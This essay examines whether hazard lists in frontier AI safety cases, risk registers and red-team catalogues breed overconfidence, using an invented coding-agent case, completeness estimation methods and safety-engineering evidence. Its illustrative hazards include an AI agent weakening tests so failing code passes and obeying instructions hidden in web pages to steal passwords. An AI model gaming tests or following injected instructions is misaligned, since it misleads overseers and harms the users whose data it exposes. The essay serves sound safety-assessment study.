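# Can listing hazards in AI safety cases create unwarranted confidence in safety?

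## Safety cases, risk registers and red-team catalogues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades. Since 2024, companies and governments have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable in existence. A safety case usually lists the ways the system could cause harm and answers each one. It therefore covers only the dangers that its writers thought of. An assessor, meaning anyone who must judge from the document whether the system is safe enough, may become more confident than the evidence justifies if they forget that the list could be missing other dangers.

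*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that, after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their own systems thoroughly. Under a safety case, reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and a board or a regulator decides.

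Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Their sample case concerns an AI model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is incapable of causing such harm because it falls short of a series of capability "red lines". The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers, a report on how the developer identified the risks, and a record of the expert consultation that set the red lines. Only these last two items bear on whether the developer tested for the right things. Buhl and colleagues use the sample to illustrate the form and do not present it as sufficient for any real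 model.

Many AI safety cases are structured as claims, arguments and evidence. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about some object, and evidence as an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. It defines an argument as the rule that links evidence, or smaller claims, to a larger claim. Claims nest, so a single top claim about the whole system rests on several narrower ones.

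In most safety cases, the narrower claims concern hazards. A hazard is a condition or course of events that could lead to harm. A pathway is a sequence of events by which a hazard leads to harm, and one hazard can have many pathways. For example, it is a hazard if an AI system obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. In one pathway, the hidden text causes the system to run a command that steals a password, and the stranger uses the password to empty a bank account.

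### An invented safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to let an AI coding agent work on its software. The agent is a language model with tools for editing files, running commands and submitting changes. The top claim of the company's safety case is that the agent is safe enough in this repository and with these permissions. The company defines "safe enough" as a chance below 1% per year of an incident costing more than a million dollars. The safety case lists four hazards. All details and figures are made up for illustration.

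| Listed hazard | Evidence | Yearly chance of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes or corrupts customer data | It has no password for the live database; in 5,000 trial tasks it ran no destructive command outside its sandbox, a sealed-off working area | 0.1% |
| The agent introduces a security flaw | An engineer reviews every change; an outside audit of 400 accepted changes turned up three minor flaws | 0.1% |
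| The agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads | Testers planted 2,000 such instructions; six worked, and none had effects outside the sandbox | 0.1% |
| The agent leaks passwords or keys | A firewall limits it to twelve approved addresses; three months of log scans found no leak | 0.1% |

Each row supports a claim that one hazard is acceptable. From these four claims the company concludes that the agent is safe enough, and that step needs more than the rows supply. The four risks together must stay under the limit, which they do, since they add up to at most 0.4%. Everything else that could go wrong must then add less than 0.6%. If *u* stands for the yearly chance of a serious incident from unlisted hazards, the whole argument has the form

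total risk ≤ 0.1% + 0.1% + 0.1% + 0.1% + *u*,

and nothing in the table bears on *u*. The company has passed from "each listed hazard is acceptable" to "the system is safe enough" by treating *u* as small without arguing for it.

How much this matters depends on how much of the total risk the list covers. If the four estimates are exact and no two hazards occur together, a list that covers 90% of the total risk implies a total of about 0.44%, and the agent passes easily. At 40% coverage the total is 1%, right at the limit. At 25% it is 1.6%, and the agent fails on the same evidence. The perceived completeness of the list is the share of the total risk that the assessor believes it covers, and in a case like this one it can decide whether the agent passes.

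The company's table leaves out some hazards that are easy to think of. An engineer might tell the agent to make some failing tests pass, and the agent might weaken the tests, letting a billing error reach customers. After months of good work from the agent, the engineers might stop reading its changes closely, which would also undercut the evidence in the second row. The table also misses a way that a listed hazard could happen. Its evidence on leaks concerns unapproved addresses and a few months of logs, but the agent might copy a key into a file that the company later publishes.

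Reviewers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. "The testers had only two days" is a defeater for the claim about hidden instructions. "The company drew up the list before the agent could browse the web" is a defeater for the step from the four rows to the top claim, and it doesn't cast doubt on any of the rows themselves. A reviewer who checks row by row whether each answer is good enough will find the problem with the testers but may well miss that the list predates the agent's web access.

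Risk registers and red-team catalogues can lead readers to make the same inference. A risk register lists identified risks, each with a rating, an owner and a countermeasure. The company's register might contain the same four hazards, rated "unlikely" or "severe", with an engineer's name beside each. A red-team catalogue records the failures found by people or programs that deliberately tried to make a system misbehave. The company's catalogue would list the six planted instructions that worked. Neither document contains a top claim. If a manager approves the agent because every risk in the register has a countermeasure, or because the engineers have fixed all six failures, the manager has supplied the top claim. In a safety case, that inference is written down, so somebody can object to it.

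Older industries have an answer to the question about *u*. According to Lee and colleagues, assurance in fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power depends on the system behaving as its designers specified and on engineers having analysed all the hazards. Engineers find the hazards with methods such as fault tree analysis, in which they work backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could produce it, and failure mode and effects analysis, in which they work out how each part could fail and what would follow. Both methods need a design with known parts, which a language model lacks. Its developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. The supplier may also change the model without notice, so the coding agent's hazard list could be out of date a month after the company approved it. The difference is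 partly one of degree, since Lee and colleagues grant that traditional safety cases already deal with human operators, incomplete observation and drift in how people run a system.

### Safety cases in use at the end of 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on them in 2024. The resulting work includes Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and a Google DeepMind safety case that has since been reviewed. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, think the AI work uses the method's name but omits much of its substance. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. They find that in the AI literature, a system typically counts as safe because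 the developer could not find problems with it at deployment. If they are right, frontier AI safety cases rely heavily on the absence of known problems. A short hazard list weakens this kind of evidence most, because developers seldom find problems they did not look for.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, contains the most direct statement by a developer about the limits of these documents. Its guidelines concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run at the frontier. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation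 or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of capability. If new abilities bring new kinds of behaviour, a hazard list drawn from the last model may not fit the next one.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation has to cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it in sandboxes, and monitoring it in real time. A member of another team then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a new problem, such as a security hole, that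 could invalidate the case.

Only some of these measures depend on the hazard list. The monitoring is meant to catch known types of misbehaviour, so it could miss a type that nobody has described. A sandbox, if it is sound, contains a misbehaving model whether or not anyone foresaw the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also calls for layered defences, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when a model goes into internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment on public release. Such layers can reduce *u*, but an assessor cannot tell from them how small it is.

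Developers also keep lists because the law expects a documented account of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its public framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as the summary of its safety measures under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is concerned with risks of severe harm, including any single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and it currently covers four categories:

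- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- harmful manipulation, such as election interference
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. It treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. These practices allow for uncertainty about how severe the risk is within a category, but not about whether a fifth category is needed. OpenAI leaves that question to internal research and outside consultation. The beta version of its earlier Preparedness Framework set up a dedicated workstream, called "unknown unknowns", for new categories of risk.

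### The argument in four premises

The worry about these documents goes beyond the fact that they have gaps. It comes down to four premises.

1. The hazard lists in real documents omit hazards that matter.
2. Assessors give omitted hazards too little weight.
3. Listing hazards can also make risk seem higher, but this opposite tendency does not cancel the neglect of what is missing.
4. An argument built to show that a system is safe makes the neglect worse.

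Safety cases, risk registers and red-team catalogues can leave assessors with unwarranted confidence, meaning a stronger belief in safety than the evidence supports. That evidence includes whatever is known about what these documents may be missing.

An omitted hazard matters here if accounting for it could change the decision. In the coding-agent case, unlisted hazards would have to add at least 0.6 percentage points of risk to do that. The second premise describes omission neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to what a description leaves out. The premise concerns the judgment people reach, whatever they say about the list, since an assessor can sincerely say that no list is complete and still put the total risk at 0.42%.

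The third premise is needed because lists can frighten people as well as reassure them. A manager who has never heard of hidden instructions might guess that the coding agent has a 0.2% chance of causing a serious incident. After reading a table of four ways it could happen, the same manager might say 2%. Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing a general description with a list of its particular forms. If its effect were large and reliable, hazard lists would make assessors too cautious, and the argument would fail however many hazards the lists left out. A safety case also gives a reassuring answer to each hazard it lists, so its net effect on confidence is hard to predict.

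The fourth premise is that whoever writes a safety case is trying to reach its top claim. Feakins and colleagues describe how a badly made case turns into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. The presumption that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise should counter this, but it works best on claims that appear in the case. A reviewer can demand better evidence for the row on hidden instructions, but not for a hazard that has no row. The first three premises are enough to support the argument's conclusion. One-sidedness affects how large the problem is, and whether it is worse for safety cases than for registers and catalogues.

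Hardly anyone disputes that hazard lists are incomplete, but their incompleteness does not show that anyone is overconfident. An assessor who makes a large enough allowance for the gaps can still reach a sound judgment from a poor list.

The four premises do not support the stronger claim that assessors would do better with no list at all. Suppose the best overall estimate of the coding agent's risk is 1.5%. An assessor who has read the safety case says 0.5%, which is too low by a factor of three. A colleague who has not read it might say 0.05% or 20%, and be much further off. Buhl and colleagues argue that a written argument helps outsiders spot shortcomings in a developer's assessment, and a hazard missing from a list is surely easier to notice than one missing from somebody's unrecorded opinion. They report that little empirical evidence exists on whether safety cases work, and that most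 practitioners believe they do. That belief is weak evidence, because if safety cases did make people overconfident, their users would probably still think well of them.

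## What a hazard list can say about the hazards it leaves out

Confidence in safety is unwarranted when an assessor's estimate of the risk is lower than the evidence supports. Let *H* be a serious incident within a year, and let *E* be all the available evidence, including the hazard list, the tests behind it, how its writers drew it up, and how well similar lists have held up in the past. The warranted estimate is P(*H* | *E*), the probability of a serious incident given that evidence. Evidence rarely supports only one number, and if it supports anything from 0.6% to 2%, only an estimate below 0.6% is clearly too confident. Whether an incident occurs doesn't settle whether the estimate was warranted, so an assessor who put the coding agent's risk at 0.1% on that evidence was overconfident even if the year passes without an incident.

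An incident either follows a pathway that the list's writers considered or follows some other one, so the warranted estimate has two parts:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H* by a listed pathway | *E*) + P(*H* by an unlisted pathway | *E*).

In the coding-agent case, the four rows make up the listed part, which is at most 0.4%, and *u* is the unlisted part. Because the split is by pathway, *u* includes ways a listed hazard could happen that no one considered, such as a key leaking through a published file.

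*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) makes the same distinction for spacecraft. It defines an analysis's completeness as the probability of failure from known causes divided by the probability of failure from any cause. If engineers calculate a 10% chance of failure from known causes and the true total is 30%, the analysis is one-third complete.

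A list's completeness here means the share of total risk that its hazards account for, which can be very different from the share of hazards it includes. A list of nine trivial hazards that omits a single grave one contains 90% of the hazards and perhaps 5% of the risk. Another list might omit fifty trivial hazards and still cover almost all of the risk. Perceived completeness is the share of risk that people believe the list covers, and it can be 90% whatever the true share is.

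Uncertainty about how complete a list is should raise the estimate of total risk. Suppose an assessor thinks the coding agent's list is equally likely to cover 90% of the total risk or 20% of it. The total is 0.44% if coverage is 90% and 2% if coverage is 20%. The average of those totals is 1.22%, so the agent fails. If the assessor instead treated the average coverage of 55% as certain, the estimate would be 0.73% and the agent would pass, but the assessor would be too confident even if that average were right.

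### The chance that the argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for mistakes that the writers of a risk assessment failed to notice. They were concerned with catastrophes to which experts assign very low probabilities, such as asteroid impacts or a disaster caused by a particle collider. They point out that the expert's figure is really the probability of catastrophe on the condition that the expert's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means "the argument is sound", the probability that a decision-maker needs is

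P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the writers of a safety case put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. An assessor thinks their argument is 99% likely to be sound, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it isn't. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If the writers did more tests and halved their own figure, the total would barely move.

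As evidence of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals. It estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also say an argument is sound only if its background theory is adequate, the model built on that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If each condition has a 99% chance of being met, the argument is only about 97% likely to be sound. An omitted hazard usually means the model is inadequate, as when an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path correctly but leaves out a planet's gravity.

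The correction is large only when the reported risk is very low. If the coding agent's safety case has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk would then be 5%, the total rises from 0.4% to 0.45%. The chance of unsoundness would have to reach about 13% before the total exceeded the agent's limit. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues is far more sensitive to this chance, because its limit is one in ten million per year. If the risk were one in a thousand when the argument is unsound, the chance of unsoundness could be at most one in ten thousand, even if a sound argument meant no risk. The retraction figures suggest that few arguments are that reliable.

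A flaw in an argument might mean that the true risk is lower than reported, not higher. Ord and colleagues argue that doubt should still raise the estimate when the reported figure is close to zero, because practically any other value is higher. This argument is weaker for a reported risk of 0.4%, since the company may have overestimated the risk in some rows. Omissions are different, because adding a missing pathway to the calculation can never lower the total.

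A single argument always leaves some doubt, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. Two arguments that start from the same hazard list aren't independent, because one omission can undermine both.

The formula needs a value for P(*X* | not *A*), and Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are hard to obtain. Two statistical methods use data to estimate what is missing.

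### Estimating the number of missing hazards

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by capture-recapture: they catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method works on hazard lists. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, another team working separately on the same system lists 25, and 10 hazards appear on both lists. The team with the longer list found 10 of the other team's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, its 25 imply a total of 50. In general, for lists of length *n*₁ and *n*₂ that share *m* hazards, the estimated total is

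*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The two lists contain 35 different hazards between them, so about 15 of the 50 are on neither.

This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that no hazards are especially easy or hard for both to find. Teams with similar training tend to notice and miss the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, but people with this training could only ever notice 40 of them. Each team finds 20 of the 40, and the lists share 10, so the formula gives a total of 40 regardless of the 60 that neither team could notice.

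The estimate can also come out too high. This happens when the overlap shrinks because the teams divide the system between them, or because the person comparing the lists counts differently worded descriptions of the same hazard as separate hazards. Even an accurate estimate gives only the number of missing hazards, so the assessor still has to judge how dangerous they are.

### Estimating the chance of a new type of failure

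*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing faced a related problem while working on the Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a type nobody has seen yet. Suppose testers record 200 failures of the coding agent, and 12 of them are the only examples of their type. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is 12/200, or 6%.

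This works because the next failure should be new to the testers about as often as a failure picked at random from the record would have been if it had come last. Of the 200 recorded failures, 12 are of a type that none of the other 199 share, so that would have happened 6% of the time.

Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the "missing mass." According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the bias of the Good-Turing estimate of this quantity shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. The missing mass is also fairly predictable in large samples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an upper bound of e^(−*ε*²*n*) on the chance that it exceeds its average by *ε* or more. For 1,000 observations and a gap of ten percentage points, the bound is less than one in 20,000.

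*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* adapts the method to searches in which most attempts find nothing of interest. Suppose six planted instructions worked in the company's 2,000 trials, and two of them each worked in a way that none of the others did. The estimated chance that the next successful instruction works in a new way is two in six, though six successes are too few to make that estimate reliable. The estimated chance that the next planted instruction succeeds in a new way is two in 2,000.

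All of this depends on the observations being independent draws from one unchanging source. Attackers don't choose tricks at random, so a trick that would turn up once in a million ordinary tasks can account for most of the attacks in the week after somebody publishes it. Testers' observations aren't independent either, because someone who finds a trick that works will usually try variations on it. The record then fills up with repeats, few types appear only once, and the estimate comes out too low. The source also changes when the agent is used differently, so 200 failures from before it could browse the web reveal little about failures that involve browsing.

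*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing estimation to machine-learning systems in deployment. It measures how much of a system's use falls in conditions with too few past examples to support reliable performance, as well as in conditions with none. That could be useful to a company whose users behave much as they did before, but it can't protect against someone who looks for the conditions with the fewest examples.

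### Separate teams analysing the same system

Capture-recapture needs two lists of the same system's hazards, and companies seldom pay for a second one. The best evidence comes from hospitals. In 2009, two teams from the same English hospital trust each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both used failure mode and effects analysis and divided the process into the same five main steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The formula above gives an estimate of about 147 failures in total, including about 64 that neither team listed.

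*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' lists with incidents that staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents (41%) were of two types that the teams had not listed. In seven, a patient had missed a dose, and in the other two, a drug chart gave the wrong route for the medicine. Missed doses were the most commonly reported failure, and the teams could have consulted their own trust's records of them.

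The 41% is a share of reported incidents, which caused minor harm or none, so the figure could be quite different for serious harm. Shebl and colleagues also found that the teams overestimated how often the failures they did list would happen. The teams expected most of them to recur at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents expected them to recur about once a year. Underreporting by staff may explain some of this gap. Still, overestimating the listed hazards will offset some of the risk from the ones a team leaves out.

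In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran a more controlled comparison at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They formed two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both teams had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. One team listed 61 risks in a two-hour structured brainstorm, and the other listed 72 in six hours using a version of failure mode and effects analysis.

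Of the 61 risks from the brainstorm, 17 fully matched a risk on the six-hour team's list and 11 partially matched one. The six-hour team gave 12 risks its highest rating, and none of these fully matched a risk from the brainstorm. Potts and colleagues applied capture-recapture, counting each partial match as half, and estimated that there were about 190 risks in total. That would leave around 80 on neither list.

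Even 190 is probably too low. Earlier investigations of the service had found that the most serious risks arise when patients move between it and other organisations, such as their family doctor's practice. Both teams largely missed these risks because the diagram they worked from covered only tasks under the service's control. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood. The six-hour team discussed whether patients understand their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the format, and then left it off the list. Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care.

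The low overlap could have causes other than poor coverage. The teams used different methods for different lengths of time, and none of the participants had used either method before. Matching the risks also took judgment, and the two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately about which risks were the same. None of this explains why both teams missed problems that earlier investigations had already found.

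Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, compared hazard lists with what the industry already knew. They studied method statements, the documents in which contractors set out how they will do a job safely, on three British projects. At most 6.7% of the statements listed every hazard they should have. Contractors identified at most 89.9% of the hazards on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway work with general construction. These percentages count hazards, so they don't measure how much risk the contractors missed. But the contractors could have known about every missing hazard, so many omissions have nothing to do with novelty.

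### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators call this problem completeness uncertainty, and they have a procedure for part of it. Analysts assess a reactor by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they list the sequences of events that could damage the core, estimate the probability of each, and add up the probabilities. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines completeness uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes from contributors to risk that the PRA leaves out. In August 2026 the NRC still listed this version as the latest.

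Drouin and colleagues separate known gaps from unknown ones. A plant's analysts may know that they have no model of earthquakes, or of accidents while the reactor is shut down. Other gaps exist because there is no agreed method for analysing the subject, such as the effects of ageing or of how the plant's staff are organised. When a known gap might affect a decision, the operator can extend the PRA to cover it, narrow the proposed change so that the gap no longer matters, or try to show that the missing risk is small.

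The most cautious way to show this is a bounding analysis, in which analysts assume the worst credible outcome. For example, they might assume that any fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out. If the risk is negligible even then, they can leave fires in that room out of the PRA. The coding agent's owners could do the same for the risk that the agent weakens a test and lets a billing error through, by assuming that every such error reaches every customer. But analysts can only bound a risk that somebody has thought of.

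For unknown gaps, the guidance relies on other measures, such as safety margins. It also has NRC staff demand more justification as the estimated risk gets closer to the limit, with the least scrutiny when the estimate is about a tenth of the limit or lower. This tenfold gap could also serve as an allowance for missing hazards, though Drouin and colleagues don't present it as one. A plant with an estimated risk at a tenth of the limit would still meet the limit if the PRA covered only 10% of the total risk. The coding agent has much less room for missing hazards, because its listed risk is already 40% of the limit.

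Everett and Dezfuli would estimate the total risk by weighing the PRA against the record of similar systems. They note that rocket failure rates have historically levelled off at about one in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than one in 500, however small the sum of its known risks. They warn that the usual practice of basing the uncertainty range only on known causes leads to overconfidence.

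### How much risk the lists have missed

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, used past accidents to work out how large a margin should be. Their most detailed case is the Space Shuttle. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used knowledge from 30 years of flights to recalculate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at earlier points. They put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at about one in 12, whereas earlier predictions for the Shuttle had ranged from one in 35 to one in 10,000.

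Benjamin and colleagues then removed from this calculation what engineers had learned from the loss of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The result approximates the risk that a detailed analysis could have found before those accidents. The full risk just before Challenger's final flight was about five times that estimate.

The gap between total and known risk varied widely among rockets. Early in the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz programme, which engineers developed in a great hurry, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. For Delta, the two were roughly equal because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, whose early failures had already exposed most of the unknown hazards. In each programme, the total risk halved over about 40 flights as engineers fixed the cause of each failure.

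Benjamin and colleagues compare a prediction about nuclear power with the outcome. A 1975 study of American reactors put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. By 2014, reactors worldwide had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is one per 5,000 reactor-years. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments in the control room misled the operators, a factor the 1975 study had left out. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that existing risk analyses did not cover. Three accidents are not many, but if the prediction had been right for all reactors, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4%. Two of the three happened outside the United States, so they are weaker evidence about the reactors the study covered.

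Benjamin and colleagues use these cases to derive a rule of thumb for how much risk analysts should add to a system's known risk. The table below gives simplified versions of their multipliers and applies each to the coding agent's listed risk of 0.4%.

| Kind of system | Extra risk, as a multiple of known risk | Share of total risk that is known | Coding agent's total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | 0 | 100% | 0.4% |
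| New, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | about 1 | 50% | 0.8% |
| New technology, significant time pressure, safety still comes first | about 2 | 33% | 1.2% |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | about 4 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule comes well before safety | up to 9 | 10% | up to 4.0% |

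With a limit of 1%, the agent passes in the first two rows of the table and fails in the rest. The multipliers are rough, and most of the data behind them come from spaceflight. The multipliers also cover "underappreciated" risks, which engineers knew of but underestimated, so they overstate the effect of omissions alone. Benjamin and colleagues classify both Shuttle disasters as underappreciated risks.

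They express the margin as a multiple because safety improvements often reduce known and unknown risks together. After the loss of Columbia, for instance, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam debris, which also helped it find damage from tiny meteoroids. A narrow fix reduces only a listed risk, so the list then covers a smaller share of the total. Suppose the coding agent's listed risk is 0.4% and *u* is 0.6%, so the list covers 40% of the total. If the company halves the risk in every row with narrow fixes, the total falls to 0.8% and the list covers only 25% of it.

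For engineering in general, the first premise is well supported for new systems and for lists that a single team drew up. It is weakest for mature systems, where years of operation have exposed most of the hazards, and for new designs that closely resemble their predecessors, as Delta did Thor. Whether an omission changes the decision also depends on how far the listed risk is below the limit. A margin of two and a half, like the coding agent's, would have been too small for the early Shuttle, Atlas or Soyuz.

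## Experiments in which people overlook what a list omits

The second premise is that assessors give omitted hazards too little weight. The best-known evidence is a 1978 experiment in which psychologists removed branches from a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start, then showed it to people.

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes, which can branch again. Engineers join causes with an OR gate if any one of them would cause the failure, and with an AND gate if the failure happens only when all of them occur at once. A flat battery and an empty tank will each stop a car from starting, so they go under an OR gate. A hospital loses all power only if the mains supply and the backup generator both fail, so those two failures go under an AND gate. If two independent causes each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of failure is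 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% under an OR gate and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% under an AND gate.

The hazard list in a safety case resembles the top of a fault tree, with all the hazards under a single OR gate.

### The car that fails to start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which 93 students saw the full tree. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a catch-all branch, "all other problems". Another 29 students saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and other-engine branches. Both pruned trees kept the catch-all.

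All participants were asked to think of problems bad enough to delay a trip by at least a minute, then estimate how many of every 100 such delays each branch caused. The estimates had to add up to 100. The instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and gave this as the reason for the catch-all.

Removing a branch from a tree diagram doesn't make cars any less likely to fail in that way, so the delays assigned to that branch should move to the catch-all. Students with the full tree assigned 7.8% of delays to the catch-all, 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition and 5.1% to mischief. Students whose tree lacked the last three branches should therefore have assigned 46.8% to the catch-all, but on average they assigned it 14.0%.

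The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The table gives the average share that each group assigned to the catch-all. The "ignored" column is a benchmark calculated from the full-tree answers. It gives the share the catch-all would get if people forgot the missing branches and divided the 100 delays among the remaining ones in the same proportions as in the full tree.

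| Group and missing branches | Share with the full tree | Share if people ignored the missing branches | Share if people fully allowed for them | Share people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

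The first group of students almost completely ignored the missing branches. Their answers for the remaining branches also fit that pattern. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, exactly as it would have if the students had forgotten the missing branches entirely.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the omissions. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to fully account for the missing branches, while students with the same pruned tree made about 4% of it. With so few mechanics, some of this difference could be chance. Still, the mechanics gave the catch-all less than half of the share it should have had, even though they were judging a kind of failure they dealt with for a living.

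The share a person gives the catch-all is how much of the problem they think the named branches miss, so the remainder is how complete they think the list is. Students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches treated the list as 86% complete, when the full-tree answers imply 53%. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and other-engine branches treated it as 77% complete, compared with an implied 39%. The mechanics treated their list as 79% complete, compared with an implied 56%.

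These "should" figures come from other people's opinions, since the researchers didn't compare anyone's answers with records of real breakdowns. Similar people gave incompatible answers depending on which tree they saw, so at least one group must have been wrong, though not necessarily the group that saw the pruned tree.

### Added detail and split branches

The researchers also varied how the tree presented the branches it included. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) reports that adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. According to Slovic and colleagues, merely mentioning a branch was enough for people to judge how troublesome it would look in full detail.

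Splitting a branch had a larger effect. For example, the researchers divided the ignition branch into an ignition system and a distribution system, without adding new causes. People attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches than when it appeared as one. At that rate, a branch blamed for 14% of failures would be blamed for about 18% after a split. Because the total is fixed at 100%, the increase has to come from the other branches, which include the catch-all. Support theory, a later account of how descriptions affect probability judgments, treats splits and omissions together.

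If this carries over to safety cases, the number of rows in a hazard table affects readers more than the amount of evidence in each row. The coding agent's owners could add forty pages of test results to their four rows without making the list seem much more complete. But if they split "the agent leaks passwords or keys" into separate rows for passwords and keys, readers might think that leaks account for more of the risk and unlisted hazards for less.

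### Forgetting, re-sorting and trust

People could underestimate the catch-all category for several reasons, some of which wouldn't harm an assessor's judgment. The simplest is that they don't think of the causes missing from the list. Psychologists call this availability, meaning that people judge something to be common if they can easily recall or imagine examples of it. A driver is more likely to think of worn spark plugs after reading "ignition system" than after reading "all other problems".

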